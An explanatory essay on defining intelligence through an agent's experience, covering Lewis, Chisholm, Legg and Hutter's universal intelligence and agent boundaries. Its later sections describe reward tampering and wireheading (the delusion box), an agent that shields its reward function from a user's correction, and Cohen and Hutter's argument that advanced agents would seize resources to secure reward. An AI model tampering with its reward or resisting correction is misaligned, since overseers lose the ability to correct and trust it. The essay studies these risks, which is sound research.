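Lewis thought a few successful tests could make a belief practically certain, but no number of them could prove it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the book is on the table. A camera gives a book-like image 90% of the time if the book is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. One such image raises the probability to 90%, a second to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%, provided the camera's errors are independent. Each further image adds less, and the probability never reaches 100%.

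In 1929 Lewis wrote that terms denote the experiences by which we apply them, but in 1946 he called this a "confusion". On his later view, the conditionals give the meaning of a statement about a book, but the word "book" refers to books, not to experiences. He also held that the conditionals could be true even when nobody was carrying out the test, and he used this to defend the reality of the physical world. One can therefore follow Lewis in analysing statements about objects as predictions and still reject the third step of Sutton's argument.

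### A book on the table

Roderick Chisholm published the most damaging objection to Lewis in 1948. He had studied under Lewis at Harvard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*.

Chisholm's argument relies on the rule that if one statement implies another, it still does so when we add any fact consistent with it. "The ball is red" implies "the ball is coloured", whatever we add about the ball's size or owner. But suppose there is a doorknob in front of someone whose fingers are permanently numb. It is false that if they seemed to reach for it, they would probably feel something hard and round. So "there is a doorknob" can't imply that conditional by itself. Chisholm argued that we can find a fact like the numb fingers for any statement about an object and any conditional about experience.

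The same thing happens with a book. Suppose a robot has a camera and an arm, and we translate "there is a book on the table" partly as "if I turn my camera towards the table, I will probably receive an image of a book". This prediction needs at least four more facts:

| Fact the prediction needs | What the robot receives if it is false | A way to check the fact | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
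| The room is lit | A black image | Turn the camera towards a white wall | A working camera |
| The camera works | A blank or scrambled image | Hold up a familiar object with the arm | A working arm and enough light |
| The robot is where it thinks it is | An image of something else | Count the turns of its wheels | Wheels that don't slip |
| Nothing blocks the view | An image of the obstacle | Reach towards the table | A working arm and touch sensor |

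All of these are facts about objects. We could add them to the statement, making it "there is a book on the table, the room is lit, the camera works" and so on, but then we would have to translate the additions into experience too. The New World Encyclopedia makes this point about adding "I am not paralyzed" to the doorknob example, and concludes that it leads to an infinite regress. The last column of the table shows how the regress begins. The translation can also become circular, if the robot checks its camera with its arm and its arm with its camera.

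Adding "probably" to the conditional doesn't remove the problem. In a storeroom that is lit for one hour a day, a camera turned towards the table at a random time will show the book at most one time in 24. The conditional is false there and true in a well-lit library, although the book is equally present in both, because the probability also depends on the lighting.

Lewis's partial answer was to include the whole scene in the sensory cue, including the appearance of daylight and a feeling of being clear-headed. The conditional would then apply only when the room looks lit. But we can choose a different fact for Chisholm's argument. There might be a mirror in front of the table, angled to show another table that is empty but just as well lit.

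### Lewis's replies

Lewis replied to Chisholm in the same year, first arguing that the rule of logic doesn't apply to statements of probability. Rain may be unlikely given that it is July, but likely given that it is July and the sky is black. Similarly, feeling something hard and round may be likely given the doorknob and the reach, but unlikely once we add the numbness.

This is correct about probabilities, but Lewis claimed more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he held that the statement about the doorknob implies the conditional itself, much as "red" implies "coloured". If it does, the conditional can't be false while the doorknob is there, whatever else is true.

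The second reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds more promising, goes through the possible cases:

- The numbness may be noticeable, for example as tingling. The sensory cue is then different, and the original conditional, which doesn't mention tingling, may still be true.
- The numbness may be recent and unnoticeable. The person's past experience still makes it reasonable to expect a hard, round feeling, so the conditional is still true in Lewis's sense, even if the expectation fails this time.
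- The numbness may be lifelong and unnoticeable. The person would then never have learned to expect that feeling from doorknobs. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Roderick Firth, one can say that the feeling was never part of what they meant by "doorknob".

This handles recent numbness only if "probably" means "probably, judging by my past experience". Sutton can't use that meaning, because the correct value of a general value function is the average of what would actually happen, regardless of what the agent has reason to expect. Suppose a robot is predicting whether its touch sensor will register contact when it reaches for a doorknob. The correct prediction is 1 if the sensor works and 0 if it broke a second ago. The doorknob is there either way, so its presence doesn't determine the correct prediction.

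Lewis wrote that his type of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" if statements about objects had no consequences for experience without extra premises about the conditions of perception. Beliefs could then support only one another, which he thought would end in scepticism.

### Testing beliefs together

Quine accepted Chisholm's point but not Lewis's pessimism. He held that a single statement about objects has no consequences for experience by itself, but that groups of statements do. "There is a book on the table" and the four facts in the table above jointly imply that the robot will receive an image of a book. If the image doesn't arrive, the robot learns only that at least one of the five statements is false, which rules out just one of the 32 possible combinations of true and false. Quine concluded that we can keep believing any statement, whatever we experience, if we change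 enough of our other beliefs. He thought this was true even of the laws of logic.

Some explanations of a failure are still better than others. Lewis argued that we don't test our beliefs as a single block, because each has its own connections to other beliefs and to experience. Suppose that people remove the book on one day in five, and that the robot's detector misses a book that is there one time in a hundred. If the robot detects no book, the chance that someone has removed it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 96%. The robot should therefore give up its belief about the book before its belief about the detector. Lewis is right that we can assign blame in this way, but the robot needed beliefs about people and detectors to do it, which supports Quine's claim that we have to rely on other beliefs about objects.

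This also affects the verification principle. A robot can't verify "there is a book on the table" in isolation, because each check relies on its other beliefs. When a check fails, the robot can still maintain its knowledge by correcting whichever beliefs most probably caused the error.

Sellars objected to Lewis's use of possible experience. A book is there for everyone, so Lewis's conditionals have to describe what anyone would experience, but each person's evidence consists of patterns in their own experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars argued that we can't understand the idea of another person's possible experience without referring to how the material world affects people and their bodies. If so, the conditionals meant to explain what we mean by "objects" already rely on objects.

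This is a bigger problem for Lewis than for Sutton, who accepts that each agent's knowledge is in its own private terms, which makes agents harder to compare. But a similar problem can arise for a single agent. A robot may learn that turning left at the door brings the book into view. This pattern depends on the position of the table and the height of the camera. If someone raises the camera by a metre, a robot that has stored only the pattern can't predict what it will see, but one that knows about heights and tables can.

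### Using objects to predict experience

In 2001 Sutton wrote that it might be impossible to express all knowledge in subjective terms, but that people should try, and that the idea was difficult to disprove, "like a null hypothesis". Chisholm had come close to disproving it half a century earlier, at least if knowledge has to be translated one sentence at a time. Sutton's essay ends with a few unfinished notes, including a reminder to relate the idea to logical positivism, the twentieth-century movement that tied the meaning of a statement to how it could be verified.

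Bolender argues that our inability to translate statements about objects into statements about sensations doesn't refute phenomenalism, since facts about objects might still depend on sensory facts. Similarly, the pixels in a digital photograph determine whether it shows a face, although nobody can define "face" as a list of pixels. In the lamp worlds, however, an agent's actual experience doesn't determine the wiring. An agent that only ever presses button 1 sees the light alternate in both B and D. To tell the two worlds apart, we have to include what it would have seen if it had pressed button 2.

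The experiential definition doesn't depend on phenomenalism in either form. It requires an agent to predict its signals but doesn't specify how. A robot can have beliefs about books, lamps and cameras, combine them to work out which image will arrive, and compare the prediction with the image. We can score the predictions without deciding how much each belief contributed, so Quine's conclusion that we test beliefs against experience as a group isn't a problem for the definition.

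By this standard, beliefs about objects are often the best way to predict experience. Suppose a robot can see a book from 40 of the places where it can stand. If the robot stores a separate prediction for each place, moving the book can make all 40 wrong, and the robot has to correct them one by one. A robot with a model of the room needs to see the book in its new position only once. It can then change one belief and recalculate what it will see from everywhere else, including places where it has never stood. This is a good reason to keep the physical world as a hypothesis, as Sutton does.

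We can treat the Eiffel Tower the same way. Sutton allows the outcome of a prediction to be an abstract state, such as being in Paris, as long as that state is itself a prediction of experience. A traveller can then predict that going to Paris and walking to the right place will end with seeing the tower. The prediction also depends on trains, daylight and the tower still standing, but the traveller has beliefs about those too.

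A robot bolted to a laboratory floor can't go to Paris, so knowing that the Eiffel Tower is there helps it predict only such things as what visitors will tell it or what pictures they will show it. Even for this robot, "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about the tower, not about visitors and pictures. But if we are measuring how well the robot can predict and control its own signals, it is reasonable to give it little credit for this knowledge.

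Sutton admits that there is a big gap between pixels and knowledge of this kind, but answers that computer power and human ingenuity are big too. That may be a good answer to engineers who doubt that an agent could learn so much from raw signals, but it doesn't answer Chisholm, whose argument would apply even if we could list every conditional. Sutton also rejects the suggestion that people should build in the important abstractions and connect them to experience later, because he says this has never worked at scale. The definition doesn't depend on whether he is right about this, because it scores an agent's predictions the same way whether the agent learned its concepts or received them from a designer.

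The definition still has a problem with facts that never affect experience. Cosmologists believe that some galaxies are so distant that their light will never reach us. Someone who accepted the rest of cosmology but denied that these galaxies exist would predict exactly the same signals as the cosmologists, so the definition would give both the same score even though one of them is wrong about the universe. This would be a serious fault in a definition of knowledge, but it matters less for a definition of intelligence. Denying the galaxies requires an extra rule that galaxies stop just beyond the point where anyone can check, and an agent with limited memory would do better to use that memory for something that improves its predictions.

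## Comparing agents that have different bodies, senses and worlds

The experiential definition scores each agent on its own experience, which raises a different objection about subjectivity. A person, a rat and a warehouse robot receive different signals and can take different actions, so comparing their scores may be like comparing marks from different exams.

### Scores that mislead

Suppose an accident leaves a mathematician able to move only one eyelid. At each time step the mathematician can either blink or not blink, so one-step empowerment is at most 1 bit. Five steps are still enough to pick out one of 32 symbols, so the mathematician could slowly dictate a proof. If the eyelid stops moving too, empowerment falls to zero, the same as a stone's, even though the mathematician may still be working on the proof.

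Differences in senses cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot has a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels and correctly predicts 90 of them at each step. Its owner adds a second camera, whose 100 black-or-white pixels show only random static. The robot will guess about half of these correctly, so its correct predictions rise from 90 to about 140 per step while its accuracy falls from 90% to about 70%. The robot is now more intelligent if we count correct predictions but less intelligent if we measure accuracy, although its software is the same.

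Measuring predictive information instead would let us ignore the static, but a camera that showed more of the room would usually still raise the score without any change to the software. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this kind of result. If two versions of a system are otherwise the same, he counts the one with more input and output channels as more intelligent. That may be reasonable for a whole robot, but most people wouldn't say they become more intelligent when they put on their glasses.

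A simple agent can look intelligent in a predictable world. In lamp world B, where the light alternates, a program with the single rule "the light will change" is never wrong, while a physicist in lamp world C, where a coin determines the light, will be wrong half the time. Reward can mislead in the same way. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a very complex world in which the agent always receives the maximum reward. The agent would have little hope of predicting its next observation, but doing nothing would be a perfect policy.

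People who test humans and animals already face these problems. Legg and Hutter mention that a written test can underrate someone with poor eyesight, and that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. Letting each species succeed in its own way doesn't help, because, as they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if we counted offspring.

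### The computational part

A natural reply is that only the agent's computation should count. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, and the accident didn't damage the mathematician's computation.

This gives the right answer about the mathematician but no way to separate the computational part from the rest. An agent's success can't be split into points from its computation and points from its body. Suppose agent X always presses button 1, while agent Y presses button 1 when the light is off and button 2 when it is on. Y does more computation, because it has to read the light. Compared with X, it earns twice as much in world D but half as much in world A. So the value of Y's computation depends on which world Y is in.

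In the abstract of his 2023 Stanford talk, Sutton writes of the "domain-independent part" of the ability to achieve goals. This suggests measuring that part by putting an agent in many different worlds and seeing how well it does across all of them. The worlds can also differ in the agent's body, because reinforcement learning treats the body as part of the environment. For example, two worlds could contain the same lamp but give the agent a different hand.

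### A sum over all worlds

Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and concluded that what most of them had in common was the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.
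- π is the agent. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions, so it doesn't include a body.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
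- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so a world that needs 12 bits counts for a quarter as much as one that needs 10.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to be 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that the simpler rule is more likely, and this assumption leads to better predictions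 on average when simpler environments have more weight.

The sum also averages out luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. After a few rounds, an intelligent player will always answer yes. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who answers yes in round 13, so a less intelligent player who misses the pattern might survive. The forum post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* also argues that testing across many environments avoids penalising agents for bad luck.

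The measure handles the misleading scores fairly well. Paralysing the mathematician or giving the robot a new camera changes the agent's world but not its rule π, so the score stays the same. A world that always gives the maximum reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it can't affect the ranking. Prediction raises the score wherever it earns reward, as in Legg and Hutter's game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

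Legg and Hutter also check the measure against a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue scores hardly any higher, because chess is one complex world among many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation should beat Deep Blue, since it can exploit some regularity in many worlds. A program that remembers the last two steps should do better still.

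Planning ahead also raises an agent's score. In one of their worlds, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The rewards halve with each step, but climbing and sliding still earns about five times as much as resting for two steps. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E, weights them as the formula does, and picks the action with the best expected result.

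Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing agents in randomly generated environments. Differences in the agents' senses would still complicate the comparison. A rat would need the signals as smells and a person might need them as pictures, and the choice could affect how well each did. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from human sense organs.

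### Ranking agents in the lamp worlds

We can illustrate the sum with just the four lamp worlds. Suppose the shortest programs for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Real programs would be longer, but these lengths make the weights add up to 1. For simplicity, we use the long-run average reward per step instead of the total.

X earns 1 in A and 1/2 in each of the others, so its score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.75. The table compares X with Y, with an agent that presses buttons at random, and with one that learns which world it is in. The learner presses button 1 until the light comes on and then presses button 2 once. If the light stays on, the learner follows Y's rule from then on. Otherwise it follows X's.

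| Agent | A | B | C | D | Score | Score if A and D swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: always button 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Y: button 1 if off, 2 if on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Random presses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X beats Y with the original weights but loses to Y if A and D swap weights. The four worlds give no basis for calling either more intelligent, because each has a rule that suits a different world. The learner comes first whatever the weights on A and D, and no choice of weights on the four worlds can put it behind X or Y, because it does at least as well as both in every world.

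The learner does so well partly because its experiment doesn't lower its score in the long run. The experiment does lower its score under Legg and Hutter's measure, because total reward can't exceed 1 and so later rewards have to shrink. Suppose having the light on gives a reward of 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and that every world starts with the light off. In A, the learner turns the light off on the second step and gets 3/4, while X gets the full 1. With the original weights, X then scores about 0.81 and the learner 0.73.

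A low score can also take as much skill as a high one. An agent that learned to keep the light off in both A and D would score 0.1875, well below random presses, although it would have to learn exactly what the learner does. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects that the measure can't recognise agents that are good at achieving a goal other than reward. This limitation comes from fixing the reward before looking at the behaviour, which the experiential definition has to do to avoid circularity.

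### How far the weights can change the ranking

The order of X and Y depends on whether A or D has the shorter program, which depends on the reference machine. Here the two programs differ by only 2 bits. A theorem shows that changing the machine increases K by at most the length of a translator that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. But even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

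Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as people chose simple machines, and they described their measure as free of subjective criteria. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The proof uses worlds designed to give a particular agent high or low rewards. AIXI, built for one reference machine, begins with some action. In one possible world, that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some reference machine gives this world 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

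A similar trick works in favour of any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing. Imagine a world that is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but where any other action brings a reward of 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this world enough weight, doing nothing will score as close as we like to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior, because an agent that believes in them never departs from the policy, since it expects that doing so would bring a reward of 0 forever.

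We can do the same to the learner by adding a version of A in which pressing button 2 breaks the lamp for good. X never presses button 2 and earns 1 there, while the learner breaks the lamp with its experiment and earns 0. X overtakes the learner if this world has more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the total weight and the other four share the rest in their original proportions. A more careful learner could tell A from D by pressing button 1 twice instead, but another lamp might break when someone presses button 1 while the light is on.

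A ranking of agents by intelligence has to leave out some worlds or give them less weight. Suppose we used no weights and called one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every world and better in at least one. That rule works in the four lamp worlds, where the learner beats X and Y. But Leike and Hutter prove that it ranks no agent above any other once we include every world that a computer could simulate, because whenever two agents behave differently, some world rewards what one of them does at that point and punishes what the other does.

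These results don't show that sensible reference machines disagree much, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. A machine can also have short translators and still be dogmatic. One of the dogmatic machines makes an agent stick to a given policy unless the agent expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet this machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily each one simulates the others, but the calculation had no solution.

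Some weights are still easier to defend than others. It seems arbitrary, for example, that button 1 and not button 2 turns the light on in A. Suppose we give each lamp world a twin with the buttons swapped, split the world's weight equally between the two, and make the light equally likely to start on or off. X then earns 1 in A and 0 in A's twin, while Y earns 1 in D and 0 in D's twin. Each averages 1/2 in the other three pairs, so both score 0.5, the same as pressing at random, whatever weights the four pairs have. An agent that works out which version it is in still scores 0.8125 with the original weights. Leike and Hutter mention a related suggestion by Legg and Joel Veness, to choose symmetrical weights that give random behaviour a score of exactly 1/2.

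Traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo, are the other main problem. Leike and Hutter trace their results to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones can't experiment for long without giving up too much reward, so it keeps whatever bias it started with. But they note that if a world has no traps and an agent cares enough about the distant future, the agent will eventually do as well as possible, provided it starts with reasonable weights and updates them correctly.

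The experiential definition therefore allows some comparisons without much argument about weights. If one agent learns to do well in nearly all the worlds we care about and another does well in only a few, the first is more intelligent by almost any weighting. If each does better in different worlds, as X and Y do, the answer depends on which worlds we think matter more. This limits the definition, but it doesn't make intelligence subjective in the way described in the objection, because people can agree on a set of worlds and test every agent in them.

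### Where the agent ends

Before testing an agent, we have to decide what belongs to it. Allowing calculators in an exam, for example, means testing the student and the calculator together instead of the student alone. The definition depends heavily on this decision because an agent's experience consists of the signals that cross its boundary.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether something counts as an agent depends on choices like these. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that we have to make a choice before we can say whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

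The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be unclear. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. The computer scientist Nan Jiang considers a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We can count the whole network and the random number generator it uses as the agent, or only the last few layers. Jiang proved that this choice affects important quantities, including which policy is optimal.

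Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn also changes what the agent has to predict. Suppose the early layers reduce an image of a million pixels to ten numbers. If those layers are part of the agent, it observes the million pixels; otherwise it observes only the ten numbers, which may be far easier to predict.

A device in lamp world D shows how much the boundary can affect a score. It has two parts, a planner and an adapter. The planner sends the command "on" at every step. The adapter senses the light and presses button 1 if it is off or button 2 if it is on.

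If the agent is the whole device, it is Y and its world is D. If the agent is only the planner, the adapter belongs to the environment, and the planner's world is A, where the command "on" turns the light on and "off" would turn it off. An agent that sends the same command every time in A is X. With the original weights, the same device scores 0.5625 as Y and 0.75 as X. Its one-step empowerment when the present light is unknown is 0 bits as Y and 1 bit as X.

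The paralysed mathematician's score also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Paralysis leaves the score unchanged only if the agent is the brain, or some part of it. If we draw the boundary at the skin, the injured nerves are inside the agent. The same sights and sounds no longer lead to the same movements, so the rule π has changed and the score falls. People who say that the mathematician is as intelligent as ever are drawing the boundary further in. How far in isn't obvious, since a stroke can damage the parts of the brain that control movement without affecting someone's reasoning.

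Abel and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but drivers can still obey speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues also suggest that we might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They haven't yet defined a reference frame mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open what it implies for intelligence.

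Their other three conditions are less of a problem for the experiential definition. For example, they point out that we can call a rule like Y's adaptive because its output changes with the light, or not adaptive because the rule itself never changes. We can score Y without settling this, because once we have fixed the boundary, the reward and the set of worlds, we only need to count the reward Y earns.

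The simplest answer to the boundary problem is that the planner and the whole device are different agents, which can have different scores just as an engine and a car can have different weights. Abel and colleagues recognise this possible answer, since choosing a boundary amounts to choosing which system to talk about. On this view, the question "how intelligent is this robot?" is incomplete until someone says which part of the robot they mean, and a fair comparison needs similar boundaries on both sides. Comparing a person's brain with a robot that includes its camera, database and internet connection would be misleading.

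The boundary also determines where the reward comes from. Legg and Hutter note that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in people this interpretation happens inside the body, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. They think a more accurate framework would consist of an agent, an environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity they treat the goal system as part of the environment. They say the framework would become meaningless if the goal system were part of the agent and under the agent's complete control, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever.

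## Agents that control their inputs instead of the world

Suppose we add two buttons to lamp world C, where a fair coin sets the light at every step. One button makes the agent's light sensor read "on" and the other makes it read "off", while the coin still sets the lamp. The reward depends on the sensor's reading. Without the buttons, the agent has no empowerment, guesses half the lights correctly and averages a reward of 1/2 per step. With them, its empowerment is 1 bit, and it can predict every observation and earn the full reward.

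Apart from the numbering of the buttons, its log file could be the same as one from world A, where the buttons do work the lamp. The experiential definition refers only to the signals in that log, so the two cases count as the same under it. Critics can object that a definition this subjective can't distinguish changing the world from changing one's view of it. Wireheading means gaining reward or pleasing inputs by interfering with the signal instead of changing what the signal was meant to measure.

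### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described a general version of these sensor buttons in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between it and the agent. One part of each action goes to the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs to turn the inner environment's signals into the agent's observations. At first the box passes these signals on unchanged.

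They then compare four agents, all variants of Hutter's AIXI, that differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What Ring and Orseau argue it will do with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Its total reward | Set its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of soon making observations that count as reaching a goal | Show itself those observations |
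| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it has ruled out | Avoid using the box consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), since no agent can earn more than 1 per step. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. In B and C, where the best average reward is 1/2, this threshold is 2/3. In A the agent can already earn 1 per step, so by this argument it has no reason to use the box.

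The goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world but the box can display the right observations in three, the agent should use the box once p exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent in effect builds its own dark room. It makes fewer mistakes learning that it has some kind of box than it would learning the particular world behind the box, and it can avoid the remaining mistakes by having the box display a predictable sequence.

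The knowledge-seeking agent prefers to avoid the box. It wrote the box's program, so it can't learn from the output which inner environment it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI.

That conclusion is less secure than the others. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that the arguments about the other three agents aren't complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking agents need very specialised goals. Noise is also a problem, because the agent treats every possible world as a deterministic program. Each coin toss in C therefore rules out the programs that would have produced the other result. The agent would count this as learning forever, although none of it would help it predict the next toss.

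### When tampering pays

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes the problem precise by separating two rewards. The inner reward measures the true value of the world's state. The observed reward is what reaches the agent after any distortion, and it is the only one of the two that the agent experiences.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information that function receives. The delusion box is an example of tampering with the information. According to the paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can and if tampering would increase its observed reward.

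Their main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to gather diamonds, but its reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function itself. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best version of each of three agents would do:

- An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
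- The second agent judges future states by its present reward function, and knows that a different function would change its later behaviour. It protects the function from the user and gathers rocks.
- The third also uses its present function, but plans as if that function would guide all its future choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or alter the function, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

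The third result requires that the reward function can't affect the rest of the world and that it evaluates states of the world, not later versions of itself. The second result also requires that the function provides no information about how the world will behave. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions may not fully hold in practice.

They also point out that nobody can identify this kind of tampering from a standard description of states, actions and rewards unless someone also specifies which part of the environment is the reward function and what its designers intended. This supports the critics, because an agent's experience contains even less information than that description.

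Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent will find out for itself whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on the signal it receives. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that the reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on the number the camera sees. If the agent makes the two numbers differ, it will learn that the reward depends on what the camera sees.

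In Hear This Idea's interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through five assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the intended hypothesis is far more plausible than the other one.
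4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward against all interference.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that judges the games. Cohen has also designed an agent for which the second assumption fails. But when all five assumptions hold, good prediction leads to wireheading, whereas a worse predictor might never discover that its reward depends on the camera.

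Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent could always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer from asteroids or people, and would therefore compete with us for all the energy on Earth.

### An experiment with limited rewards

In Ring and Orseau's model, the box can supply full reward forever. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when tampering can earn only limited reward. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three artificial needs and received extra reward for reducing them. Some agents could take an action that reset all three needs to zero.

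Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's total drive, which is the sum of the squares of its needs, starts at 0.75. The extra reward at each step is the fall in drive. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can't total more than 0.75 however often the agent resets its needs.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it. The agents' own reward didn't favour this failure. Metoyer calculated afterwards that, on all 200 layouts checked for each task, an agent could earn a reward of at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also completing the task.

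The agents that failed behaved almost at random, so they were poor at maximising even the reward they received. The experiential definition correctly gives them a low score. The experiment shows that an easy source of reward can stop a standard learning method from finding something better, but it isn't evidence that highly capable agents would make the same mistake. Subtracting 0.1 from the agents' reward for each reset restored success in every run.

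### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related question about people when he asked whether you would plug into a machine for the rest of your life if it could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you won't remember plugging in. Other people can use machines too, so you needn't stay outside to help them.

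Nozick was arguing against the view that our well-being depends only on how our lives feel from the inside. Hedonism, which says that only pleasure and pain matter, is the best-known version. If most people would refuse the machine, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

This is a claim about what makes a life go well, not about ability. A physicist who plugs into the machine may be making a terrible choice, but it doesn't make them worse at physics. The machine also differs from the delusion box, which lets an agent go on choosing its inputs at every step. Someone who has programmed the rest of their life in advance, and then forgotten doing so, can neither change what happens next nor reliably predict it. Under the experiential definition, they would count as having little control, however pleasant their life was.

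Researchers also dispute whether people refuse the machine because they value reality. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students, or 84%, preferred reality in Nozick's scenario. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, might explain this. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Only 13% chose reality when it meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, a detail Rowland points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). When reality meant life as a millionaire in Monaco, half preferred to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% figure as evidence of status quo bias, but the prospect of prison could also explain it.

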